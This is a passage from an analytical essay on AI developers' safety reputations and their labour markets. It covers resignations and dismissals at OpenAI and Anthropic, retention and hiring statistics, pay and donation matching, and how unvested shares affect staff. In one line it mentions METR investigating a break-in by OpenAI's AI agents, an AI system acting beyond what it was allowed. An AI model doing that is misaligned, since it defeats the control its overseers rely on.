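Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer gained from talking up the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

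In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were locked in a race to be first. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His exit shows that someone can give up valuable shares to leave a developer without having seen it break a promise.

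Two senior people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his post. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If senior researchers are also the most skilled, this suggests that a careful developer could save the most on its best-paid people. But Marks was giving his impression of the industry, which he knows mainly from working at a company that recruits people who are worried about AI.

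Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, left at about the same time as Coxon. In December he published an open letter to his former colleagues. He was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). He argued that Anthropic's belief that only it could be trusted to build safe AI had sped up the race.

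At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* that the company's investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work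 required a high degree of trust.

A candidate can't tell from outside which account is right. A careful company also has to protect secrets. But the three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. If it does, candidates will hear less from insiders and will have reason to give OpenAI less credit when its staff don't complain.

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which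 grow as systems become more capable. He said again that the culture was broken in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI says it keeps improving its safety measures.

Published safety reports can be a poor guide to how a developer works. A job candidate could have learned more about how OpenAI works from Robinson's resignation than from reading all 12 of the reports he was responsible for.

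### What the threat of exit costs a developer

These departures support the hiring argument in one way, because if staff will leave when a company becomes less careful, cutting back on safety is more expensive than it appears. An OpenAI investor quoted by Curi said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep the best researchers.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to staff concerns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A spokesperson acknowledged the internal debate but said that OpenAI based its policies on what it saw in its own technology.

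Executives probably worry less about the cost of replacing people than about losing a few whom money can't easily replace, or who start a competitor. If a departure costs half a year's pay, as in the earlier example, replacing 100 researchers on $1 million a year would cost $50 million. Seven people who left OpenAI started a company that investors now value at about $1 trillion.

OpenAI's case also suggests that less careful employers can benefit from concerned researchers. By threatening to leave a less trusted company, these researchers can make it more careful. That raises r in the formula and reduces what the more trusted rival saves on wages.

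Such staff also create problems. Curi reports that policymakers find the AI companies inconsistent, opposing a proposal at one point and later supporting it. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, though a White House official praised the company as a partner. Any deal that executives make with the government or with each other may also have to satisfy their leading scientists, which slows decisions, including some that would make AI safer.

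A developer that recruits people for their concern about AI also hires its best-informed critics. They can see how the company works, other researchers trust them, and many feel obliged to speak out. According to Nolan, most public criticism by departing researchers until 2026 had been aimed at OpenAI, and Coxon's resignation was striking partly because Anthropic had a reputation for being careful.

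The cost is highest when staff disagree about what care requires. Amodei believes Anthropic can influence the industry most by being at the front of it. Calvin's criticisms include $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, both of which Amodei regards as ordinary business. Someone who shares Amodei's view will think a faster model helps safety, while someone who shares Coxon's will think it makes things worse. Anthropic can't satisfy both, and a pay rise may not be enough to keep the one who loses the argument.

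### The break before Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They alleged that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying in its own interest. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed it by the next evening.

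The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents its signatories as a rare coalition. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several leaders of campaigns to pause AI, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company. Most signatories had little to lose by signing, and some have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. The number of signatures adds little evidence about Anthropic's conduct beyond the facts behind the complaint, such as the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy.

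Criticism from within the safety community does more damage to recruitment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems on their own. The same day, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (as So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would build it more safely than others would. But he argued that anyone who does so has a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

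An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to show that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. But three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

The break could shrink the supply of motivated candidates. The most committed people are the most likely to follow the dispute, and several signatories, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, work at universities where Anthropic might hope to recruit. In the example of 1,000 researchers, if the 100 who care most about safety refused to join, the developer would have to fill their places with people who care less, which would reduce the wage discount for everyone.

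| Researchers hired | Saving before | Saving after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $32 million | $28 million |
| 500 | $50 million | $40 million |
| 800 | $32 million | $16 million |

A large company loses most, because it was already hiring people who care only a little.

Many concerned people still work in the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. But signing a letter is much easier than taking a pay cut, and even if all the signatories joined Anthropic, they would fill only about a quarter of its 5,300 jobs.

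Some motivated candidates have never considered working for a rival developer. Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from a grant-making organisation to a job helping to design Claude's character in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. If someone's best alternative is a charity, Anthropic might have to pay her more than the charity would, even though she cares deeply about safety. Losing such people would hurt Anthropic's research without raising its pay bill.

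Researchers who are still choosing between developers care more about how Anthropic compares with its rivals than about its reputation alone. The signatories accuse those rivals of racing too, and OpenAI has had to explain dismissals and resignations of its own. If a researcher's confidence in Anthropic falls from 80% to 60%, and her confidence in OpenAI from 40% to 20%, the gap is still 40 points, and she will still give up $40,000 a year to work for Anthropic.

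## Hiring, pay and retention at AI developers

If researchers prefer to work for a careful developer, they should stay there longer, accept less pay, or choose it over rivals equally keen to hire them. Anthropic is the developer best known for safety, so most of the evidence comes from comparing it with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### How long people stay

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in the technology industry. It calculated the share of each company's recruits who still worked there two years after joining.

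| Company | Still there after two years | Implied share leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

The last column is based on the assumption that people leave at a steady rate. If each departure costs half a year's pay, as in the earlier example, the difference between OpenAI's departure rate and Anthropic's is worth nearly $40,000 a year for a researcher earning $1 million, and the difference between DeepMind's and Anthropic's is worth less than $6,000.

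SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves, so anyone who leaves without updating their profile still counts as an employee. The rates cover all staff, so they may not hold for researchers, and they don't separate resignations from dismissals. Meta's rate covers the whole company because LinkedIn has no separate entry for its AI division. SignalFire left out xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek because they were too new. The firm also uses its data to help the start-ups it funds, so the report is partly an advertisement.

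Anthropic's retention rate is based on a small group. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. With only 85 people, chance could move the rate by about nine percentage points in either direction, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind means very little. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably too large to be chance.

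Thirteen per cent of 375 people is about 50. Only a handful of people publicly said they left OpenAI over safety in those years, so either many others left for the same reason without saying so, or most of the gap has another cause.

Anthropic's early recruits from the AI safety community are the people one would most expect to stay for the mission. Nearly all of its current staff joined later, and their retention rate could be quite different.

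SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that about 52% of engineers at ordinary technology companies were still with their employer after four years. If they left at a steady rate, 72% would have remained after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI. So more than a third of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI could come from unusually high turnover at OpenAI. The companies that kept engineers longest included Google, Netflix and Apple, so employers can retain staff without a mission to prevent harm from AI.

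### Moves between developers

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. These ratios don't show how many people moved, since 11 moves against one give the same ratio as 110 against ten. This is why DeepMind could keep nearly as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, despite the lopsided ratio.

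Some imbalance would arise even if engineers had no preference. A large company has more people to lose, and a company that is hiring quickly takes more people from everyone. Suppose the number of moves from one company to another is proportional to the first company's staff multiplied by the second company's hiring. In 2023 OpenAI had about 570 employees on average and added 395, while Anthropic had about 190 and added 215. The expected ratio of moves in Anthropic's favour is then

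(570 × 215) / (190 × 395) ≈ 1.6

SignalFire's ratio is five times as large. If SignalFire had already adjusted it for company size, the preference for Anthropic would be even stronger. The calculation measures hiring by net growth and covers only one of the two years SignalFire studied, but engineers do seem to have preferred Anthropic, for whatever reason.

Fortune (2026) reports more recent data from Zeki on how many research and advanced-engineering staff AI developers hire for each one who leaves. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

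These ratios of hires to departures depend on growth as well as retention. A company that loses 40 people a year has a ratio of 22 if it hires 880 and a ratio of 2 if it hires 80, although retention is the same in both cases. Anthropic was growing very fast in 2025, so its ratio would have been high even with ordinary retention. The decline in DeepMind's ratio might mean that more people are leaving, or only that it is hiring fewer.

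Counts of Meta's hires and departures also differ. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cites SignalFire data in which Meta gained two engineers for each one it lost over a year. By the count in 宁's commentary, Meta hired slightly fewer research scientists than it lost, while Zeki's figure is about three hires per departure. The three counts cover different groups of staff and different periods. Semafor adds that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to judge because both companies are so small and new.

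### What Anthropic pays

Anthropic's employee costs of $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 are the most useful figure for what a safety-focused developer pays. Divided among the roughly 5,300 staff it had on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), they come to about $1.3 million per person annualised, which matches Kabir's average. If the company was still growing during the quarter, its average headcount was lower and each employee cost somewhat more.

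Anthropic's labour costs probably include share-based pay. Sacra, a research firm, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 15%, excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. On revenue of $17 billion, that margin is a profit of about $2.5 billion, but Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, so the adjustments total about $3.1 billion. A donation-matching programme accounts for $2.0 billion of this (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the company adjusted for nothing else, the remaining $1.1 billion is share-based pay.

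If the $1.7 billion includes those shares, then salaries, bonuses and benefits come to about $600 million, or roughly $450,000 a year for each employee. If it doesn't, total pay averages $2.1 million a year, including $1.3 million in cash. That much cash is hard to believe for a workforce that includes salespeople and office staff.

Even a pay bill that includes shares understates what employees receive. Accounting rules generally value a grant on the day the company makes it, so the bill leaves out later gains. Many private companies also grant share units that vest only if the company lists its shares or is sold, and they record no cost for these units until that happens. If Anthropic did this, part of the cost would have appeared only after its listing in November.

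The $1.7 billion bill can't include donation matching, which came to $2.0 billion. Anthropic adds to its employees' gifts to charity, and in that quarter the programme cost about $377,000 per employee. Matching attracts people who care about more than money, because someone who plans to give away most of her wealth may value it almost as much as pay, while someone who plans to keep hers gets nothing from it.

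Donation matching also weakens the case for taking a higher salary elsewhere and donating the difference. If Anthropic matched each gift dollar for dollar, an employee of a rival would have to give $200,000 to do as much good as an Anthropic employee who gave $100,000. Anthropic could then pay its employee less than the rival would, but it would spend part of the saving on matching gifts.

### Whether the pay gap is a discount

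OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £2.3 million (roughly $3 million) per employee in 2025, more than twice Anthropic's average. Salaries alone averaged about £790,000 (roughly $1 million) in London, compared with perhaps $450,000 for all cash pay and benefits at Anthropic. Both companies seem to pay about two-thirds of the total in shares.

The very large gap between these figures may not reflect a wage discount, because the two groups of employees differ greatly. OpenAI had only 110 people in Britain, and a small foreign office may consist largely of researchers, whereas Anthropic's figure covers its entire staff. The figures are also from different years, and the cost of shares depends on what each company was worth when it granted them.

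The mix of jobs could explain the whole gap. Suppose a third of Anthropic's employees are researchers who cost $3 million each and the rest cost $450,000 each. The average is then $1.3 million, with no discount. The average would also be $1.3 million if the researchers cost $2.4 million each, a 20% discount, and everyone else cost $750,000.

Pay at Meta and Google is even harder to compare. Their published accounts cover staff costs across the whole company, and AI researchers are a small minority of employees, so the average is almost no guide to pay in Meta's superintelligence division or at DeepMind.

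Anthropic's success in hiring suggests that it has not tried to cut pay as far as it could. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that candidates accept 88% of Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95% in sales and marketing. An employer that used its reputation mainly to save on wages would get more refusals. In the example of 1,000 researchers, a developer filling 500 jobs saved the most by offering a wage that half the researchers would turn down.

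Screening for values is another explanation for the acceptance rate. Every Anthropic candidate has an interview about the company's culture and values. Nick Lewis, who runs its sales and marketing recruitment, told SignalFire that the company will turn away even top candidates who don't share its mission. Some of these people would have refused an offer, so rejecting them first raises the acceptance rate. The screening also gives other candidates a reason to overstate their commitment.

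Salespeople accept job offers more often than engineers do, probably because fewer companies compete to hire them. They are unlikely to be more worried about AI than engineers are. This fits the prediction that how much an employer can gain from its reputation depends heavily on workers' other offers.

### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025 Meta began hiring for a new division, Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers personally to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop.

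OpenAI lost the most people. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026), an automated survey of press reports, found 38 direct moves by technical researchers and research leaders between January 2025 and August 2026. Fourteen were from OpenAI to Meta and five from DeepMind to Meta. Judging by the counts for other routes, at most four were from Anthropic to Meta. The exact figures are unreliable, since Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) counts only 12 moves from OpenAI to Meta, ten of them in June and July 2025.

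Anthropic was also smaller, with about 40% as many employees as OpenAI at the end of 2023. If that ratio still held in 2025, Anthropic would have lost five or six people to Meta at OpenAI's rate. Losing four would not be much better than that, but losing one would be. Press reports also miss people who turned Meta down and people who aren't well known.

Dario Amodei said on a podcast that he would not match Meta's offers. He thought it would be unfair to pay some engineers far more than equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and said employees were staying anyway.

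Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers may be the best evidence of a wage discount at Anthropic, because anyone who turned down such an offer was working for less than she could have earned elsewhere. But he could have had reason to refuse without counting on concern for safety to keep staff. Suppose Meta offered ten engineers $5 million a year more than they earned. Matching those offers would cost $50 million a year, or $1 billion if 200 equally good employees expected the same raise. A company with no reputation for safety could also decide that losing a few of the ten was cheaper.

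The people who stayed may have expected Anthropic's shares to rise in value. By the listing in November 2026, employees held stakes worth about $44 million on average, according to Fore (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*), so turning Meta down did not necessarily leave them worse off financially.

Meta struggled to keep the people it had paid heavily to recruit. Axios reports that several left quickly, some for OpenAI. In September 2026, a researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year, according to Kabir. If the package vested evenly over four years, the researcher gave up about three-quarters of it. Some people will evidently give up very large sums, including to join developers not known for being especially careful.

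Google lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI. Keenable counted five people, including Jumper, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic that month.

A reputation for safety should help most in this contest if it lets a developer hire better people at the same pay. Yet in Keenable's *30 researchers changed frontier labs in 2026* (2026), which covers moves up to early September, Anthropic and OpenAI each gained nine researchers, far from the 8-to-1 ratio in Anthropic's favour that SignalFire found among engineers in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's advantage may have shrunk, or it may never have extended to the most famous researchers, who get the most offers, but thirty moves are too few to tell.

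### Other reasons to join or stay

SignalFire's main report attributes Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work, intellectual debate and career paths that don't force people into management. It adds that developers like Claude and that engineers often want to work on products they use, but it does not list safety as a reason. SignalFire's article with Lewis, published two months later, calls Anthropic's mission its strongest attraction. Both give the same 80% retention rate, so the new explanation came from an Anthropic recruiter rather than from new data.

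Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, is a small piece of evidence against the view that a safety mission helps AI developers retain staff. Although the company's safety mission is explicit, Meta hired its chief executive in 2025. One executive's choice shows little about researchers in general.

Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year despite having plenty of money and a distinguished founding team. The latest to leave was Lilian Weng, who said being a co-founder was damaging her health and she wanted a more focused job. Axios cites a report that she then rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Keenable counts five researchers who went from Thinking Machines to OpenAI and two to Meta.

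Good colleagues and a founder's stake were not enough to keep these people. Larger developers could offer them more computing power and a more established research programme. But computing power alone can't be enough, because Meta has plenty and still lost some of its expensive recruits. Anthropic and OpenAI both have computing power and leading models, and before their listings they also offered shares that employees expected to rise in value. That combination could explain why the two companies attracted equal numbers of well-known researchers in 2026 despite their different reputations for safety.

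DeepMind's 78% retention rate is harder to interpret. It was almost as high as Anthropic's, although DeepMind had no fast-rising start-up shares to offer and a weaker reputation for putting safety ahead of business. Its long record in science may help it keep staff. Many of them are in London, so leaving for a rival may mean moving abroad, and British courts may enforce a reasonable noncompete, while California law makes most of them void. If these factors explain DeepMind's retention, a developer can keep its people without being thought the most careful. But DeepMind has had safety researchers for many years, and some of its employees may regard it as careful too.

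SignalFire compared more than 20 technology companies and found that those most active in open-source software, whose code anyone can use, attracted stronger engineers but kept them for slightly less time. The correlation with retention was −0.27, which could easily be due to chance with so few companies. Still, a reputation for safety could similarly attract people who later leave because they disagree with the company's choices.

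Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop in February 2026, and four months later it hired Jumper and four of his colleagues. This is rough evidence, but hiring would probably have become harder if the commitment had been the company's main attraction. The recruits may not have cared about the commitment, or they may have thought Anthropic was still more careful than Google.

Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of improving models. This gives them a new reason to put money first. Someone who expects only three more years of very high pay will find a 10% cut harder to accept than someone who expects thirty years of it.

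### Data that could isolate the effect of safety

Developers already have much of the information that outsiders lack. Anthropic refused to match Meta's bids, so each employee with an offer faced a pay gap. A record of those gaps and of who left would show how much pay people would give up to stay. If half of those offered an extra $3 million a year had left, the typical person would have valued staying at about $3 million a year. That figure would include everything that made people want to stay at Anthropic, including its shares.

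Records of the offers that candidates rejected would help more, provided they included the terms. A researcher would need the salary, the number and value of the shares, the vesting schedule, the computing power and the freedom to publish in every offer a candidate received, including the one accepted. Comparing offers made to the same person would remove the bias caused by differences in ability between candidates, as it did in Stern's study of biologists.

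Data on candidates' competing offers would not be enough to isolate the value they place on safety, because there are so few frontier developers. If someone turns down $1.2 million from OpenAI to earn $1 million at Anthropic, she gives up $200,000 for everything she likes better about Anthropic. Data on more candidates with the same two offers would not show how much of that was for safety.

Changes at one company over time could separate them. Suppose a developer withdraws a safety promise, and acceptance of its offers then falls from 90% to 80% among candidates who had said they cared about safety, but only from 86% to 84% among the rest. The difference between the two falls, eight percentage points, is a reasonable estimate of the promise's effect on the concerned group. If cutting annual pay by $100,000 also lowers that group's acceptance rate by eight points, the promise was worth about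 $100,000 a year to those in the group who were close to refusing.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 88% to 83%, such a study would need about 770 offers before the change and 770 after it. A company of Anthropic's size probably makes that many, but most would not go to top researchers. The study would also miss people who stopped applying because of the change.

A developer could instead run an experiment, randomly varying whether its first message to a potential recruit describes its safety practices, much as Hedblom and colleagues did with charity work. This would work best for a company that AI researchers know little about. Most already have an opinion of Anthropic that a paragraph in an email is unlikely to change.

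## How pay in shares changes the bargain

Pay in shares can make a job offer look like a wage discount when it isn't one. Suppose a rival offers a researcher $1.5 million a year in cash. The careful developer offers $400,000 in cash and shares now worth $600,000, for a total of $1 million and an apparent discount of a third. If she expects the shares to double before she can sell them, she values the offer at $1.6 million, more than the rival's.

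Let C be the cash, S the current value of the shares, W the rival's offer and g the factor by which she expects the shares to grow. The discount she thinks she is accepting is

1 − (C + g × S) / W

| What she expects the shares to do | Value of the offer to her | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Halve | $0.7 million | 53% |
| Stay the same | $1.0 million | 33% |
| Rise by half | $1.3 million | 13% |
| Double | $1.6 million | −7% |

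She breaks even if the careful developer's shares rise by 83%. If the rival also pays in shares, she has to compare the two companies' prospects. Suppose the rival's $1.5 million is $500,000 in cash and $1 million in shares that she also expects to double. That offer is worth $2.5 million to her, so by joining the careful developer she gives up $900,000, or 36% of the rival's offer.

Risk also affects how much an employee values shares. If the careful developer's shares are equally likely to quadruple or become worthless, they double on average, but someone whose satisfaction rises with the log of her income would value the whole offer at only about $1.06 million. That is about $440,000 less than $1.5 million in cash, so she would need another reason to accept, which could be safety.

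The developer saves $500,000 in all these cases, because investors would have paid it only $600,000 for the same shares. But if the saving comes from her optimism, a careless company whose shares excite recruits could save just as much. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2005) found that companies' grants to middle managers fitted two explanations: shares attract people who are optimistic about the company, and they make it costly to leave.

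Employees who were optimistic about Anthropic's shares have done well so far. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes an earlier sale at a $350 billion valuation, open to current and former staff with at least a year's service. The company listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Shares worth $600,000 at the earlier valuation would have been worth up to $2.6 million at the listing, depending on dilution from new shares. Adding the $400,000 in cash would bring the total to nearly twice the rival's offer in the example.

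A developer could separate concern for safety from hopes that the shares will rise by letting candidates choose between $600,000 in shares and $600,000 in cash. Anyone who joined and chose the cash would be giving up $500,000 for some reason other than the shares.

### People who come for the money

In *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, Delfgaauw and Dur (2007) model an employer that can't see how much each candidate cares about the work. Higher pay makes it easier to fill a job, but it also attracts people who care less.

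In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, a careful developer that pays $100,000 less than its rival attracts 500 of them, who would give up $150,000 on average to work there. Now suppose all 1,000 expect the careful developer's shares to bring them an extra $60,000 a year. Then 800 want to join, and the average amount they would give up falls to $120,000. With an expected gain of $100,000, all 1,000 want to join and the average is $100,000, so wanting to join no longer shows that someone cares about safety.

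Field experiments on whether better rewards attract less motivated people have had mixed results. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a recruitment drive for public jobs in poor parts of Mexico, in which each recruitment site was randomly assigned an advertised salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests, had earned more in previous jobs and were at least as motivated by public service.

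*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports on work with the Zambian government as it recruited community health workers. Advertisements emphasised career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career advertisements attracted applicants who cared less about helping others on average, but only the less able applicants differed in this way. The people hired through the career advertisements were more able than those hired through the service advertisements and just as concerned for others. They also visited more households, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

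Deserranno (2019) found the opposite in Uganda, in *Financial Incentives as Signals*. She varied what potential applicants expected to earn as health promoters, a new job that people there knew little about. When they expected to earn more, they thought the job did less for the community, and the most public-spirited people were less likely to apply. Those people stayed longer and performed better when they took the job.

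Applicants in Uganda may have reacted differently because they had to guess the job's purpose from its pay. AI researchers know far more about Anthropic, but they disagree about whether it is careful, so its pay could still affect what they think of its motives. The Zambian result suggests that a developer can offer large rewards and still hire motivated people if it selects well from a bigger pool of applicants. But none of these experiments tested rewards worth decades of pay, and the higher salary in Mexico was only a third above the lower one.

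### The question about shares falling to zero

A source told Mills that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer recruits are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked in the culture interview how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions but no full script, which could explain the difference. Candidates also describe in the interview a moral quandary they have faced.

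The question about shares addresses the right problem, but candidates can easily answer it insincerely. Some spend thousands of dollars on coaching for these interviews. Mills also quotes an anonymous post on the workplace site Blind by a candidate who had admitted that they would not be happy if the shares became worthless, and who thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If Anthropic rejects people for answers like that, it may lose honest candidates and keep those who have learned what to say. The interview probably does less to identify sincere candidates than to discourage people who find such questions absurd and to tell recruits what the company may ask of them later.

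A candidate's history is harder to fake. Someone who spent years in a badly paid safety job when she could have earned more elsewhere has shown that she will give up money. But few people have such a history, so a company hiring thousands can't rely on it.

Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers either, according to a source familiar with its process. This stops a candidate from using a rival's bid to recover a wage discount. It is also a crude test of motivation, since a candidate with a much higher offer elsewhere has to accept less or turn the job down. But she may accept because she expects the shares to rise, so accepting is good evidence of motivation only if the shares are unlikely to make her rich.

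Anthropic evidently doesn't expect its mission to let it hire senior software engineers cheaply. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic told investors that competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense.

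### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). The next day they closed at $88.30.

EconoTimes calculated the average employee's $44 million stake by valuing the 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units in the prospectus at the offer price. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once it vests. Subtracting what staff would pay to use their options lowers the average to about $43 million before tax.

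Most employees have much less than the average. Hill, an investment firm, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million each, and that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees held more than $10 million (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*). The median stake is therefore probably around $10 million. These are estimates from a model, because the prospectus gives only totals. CNBC's count of employees with more than $100 million is lower, at 400 or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*).

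Employees can't yet turn most of this into cash. They could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Someone with a fully vested $10 million stake could have made up to $1 million before tax from the first sale. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day limit at 315 million shares for staff, former staff and non-founder directors together, worth $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how many they sold.

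Anthropic also considered allowing ordinary employees to sell shares only through trading plans set up in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Under such a plan, an employee who learned that a safety problem would delay a release could not rush to sell before investors found out.

By 5 December the shares had traded for little more than two weeks, which is too short for departures to show how wealth affects staff. Departures in early 2027 will be a better test. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

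### Staying for the shares

EconoTimes reported that none of the restricted stock units had vested by the day of the listing. At $83 a share, they were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee. If an employee's $16 million vests evenly over four years, she forfeits $4 million for each year she leaves early. That is 40 times the $100,000 a year that a researcher in the earlier examples would give up to work for a careful developer.

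Staff with that much at stake will mostly stay whatever they think of the company's safety record, though some will still leave, as Coxon did two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Anthropic's retention rate after the listing will therefore be poor evidence that staff trust it on safety. A reputation for safety also saves less on turnover when the shares would have kept people anyway.

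Unvested shares can give employees a much stronger reason to stay than the employer planned. A developer that grants $600,000 of shares over four years expects each year's instalment to be worth $150,000. If the share price then quadruples, an employee who leaves a year early gives up $600,000. A rival can replace the lost shares with its own, but it then has to pay for the rise in the first company's share price.

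Unvested shares also make it harder for staff to influence the company, because a threat to resign over safety is less credible if executives know how much the person would forfeit. In Besley and Ghatak's model, motivated workers put in less effort when their employer abandons its purpose, so disillusioned people who stay for their shares may do worse work.

### A personal stake in revenue

If a safety decision reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, the average employee's stake would fall by about $440,000, the median stake by about $100,000 and a $100 million stake by $1 million. A researcher who would give up $100,000 in pay to work for a careful company could therefore lose more than that from a single safety decision.

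Ordinary share price movements are larger still. Between the first day's close and the second's, the average employee lost about $4.7 million on paper, more than three times what Anthropic spends on an employee in a year. A 10% wage discount is a minor part of her finances by comparison.

Most employees have little effect on the share price. An engineer who objects to a launch bears only a tiny part of any loss she causes, so her shares give her little reason to stay quiet. Shares matter more when employees act together or when one of them has the power to decide.

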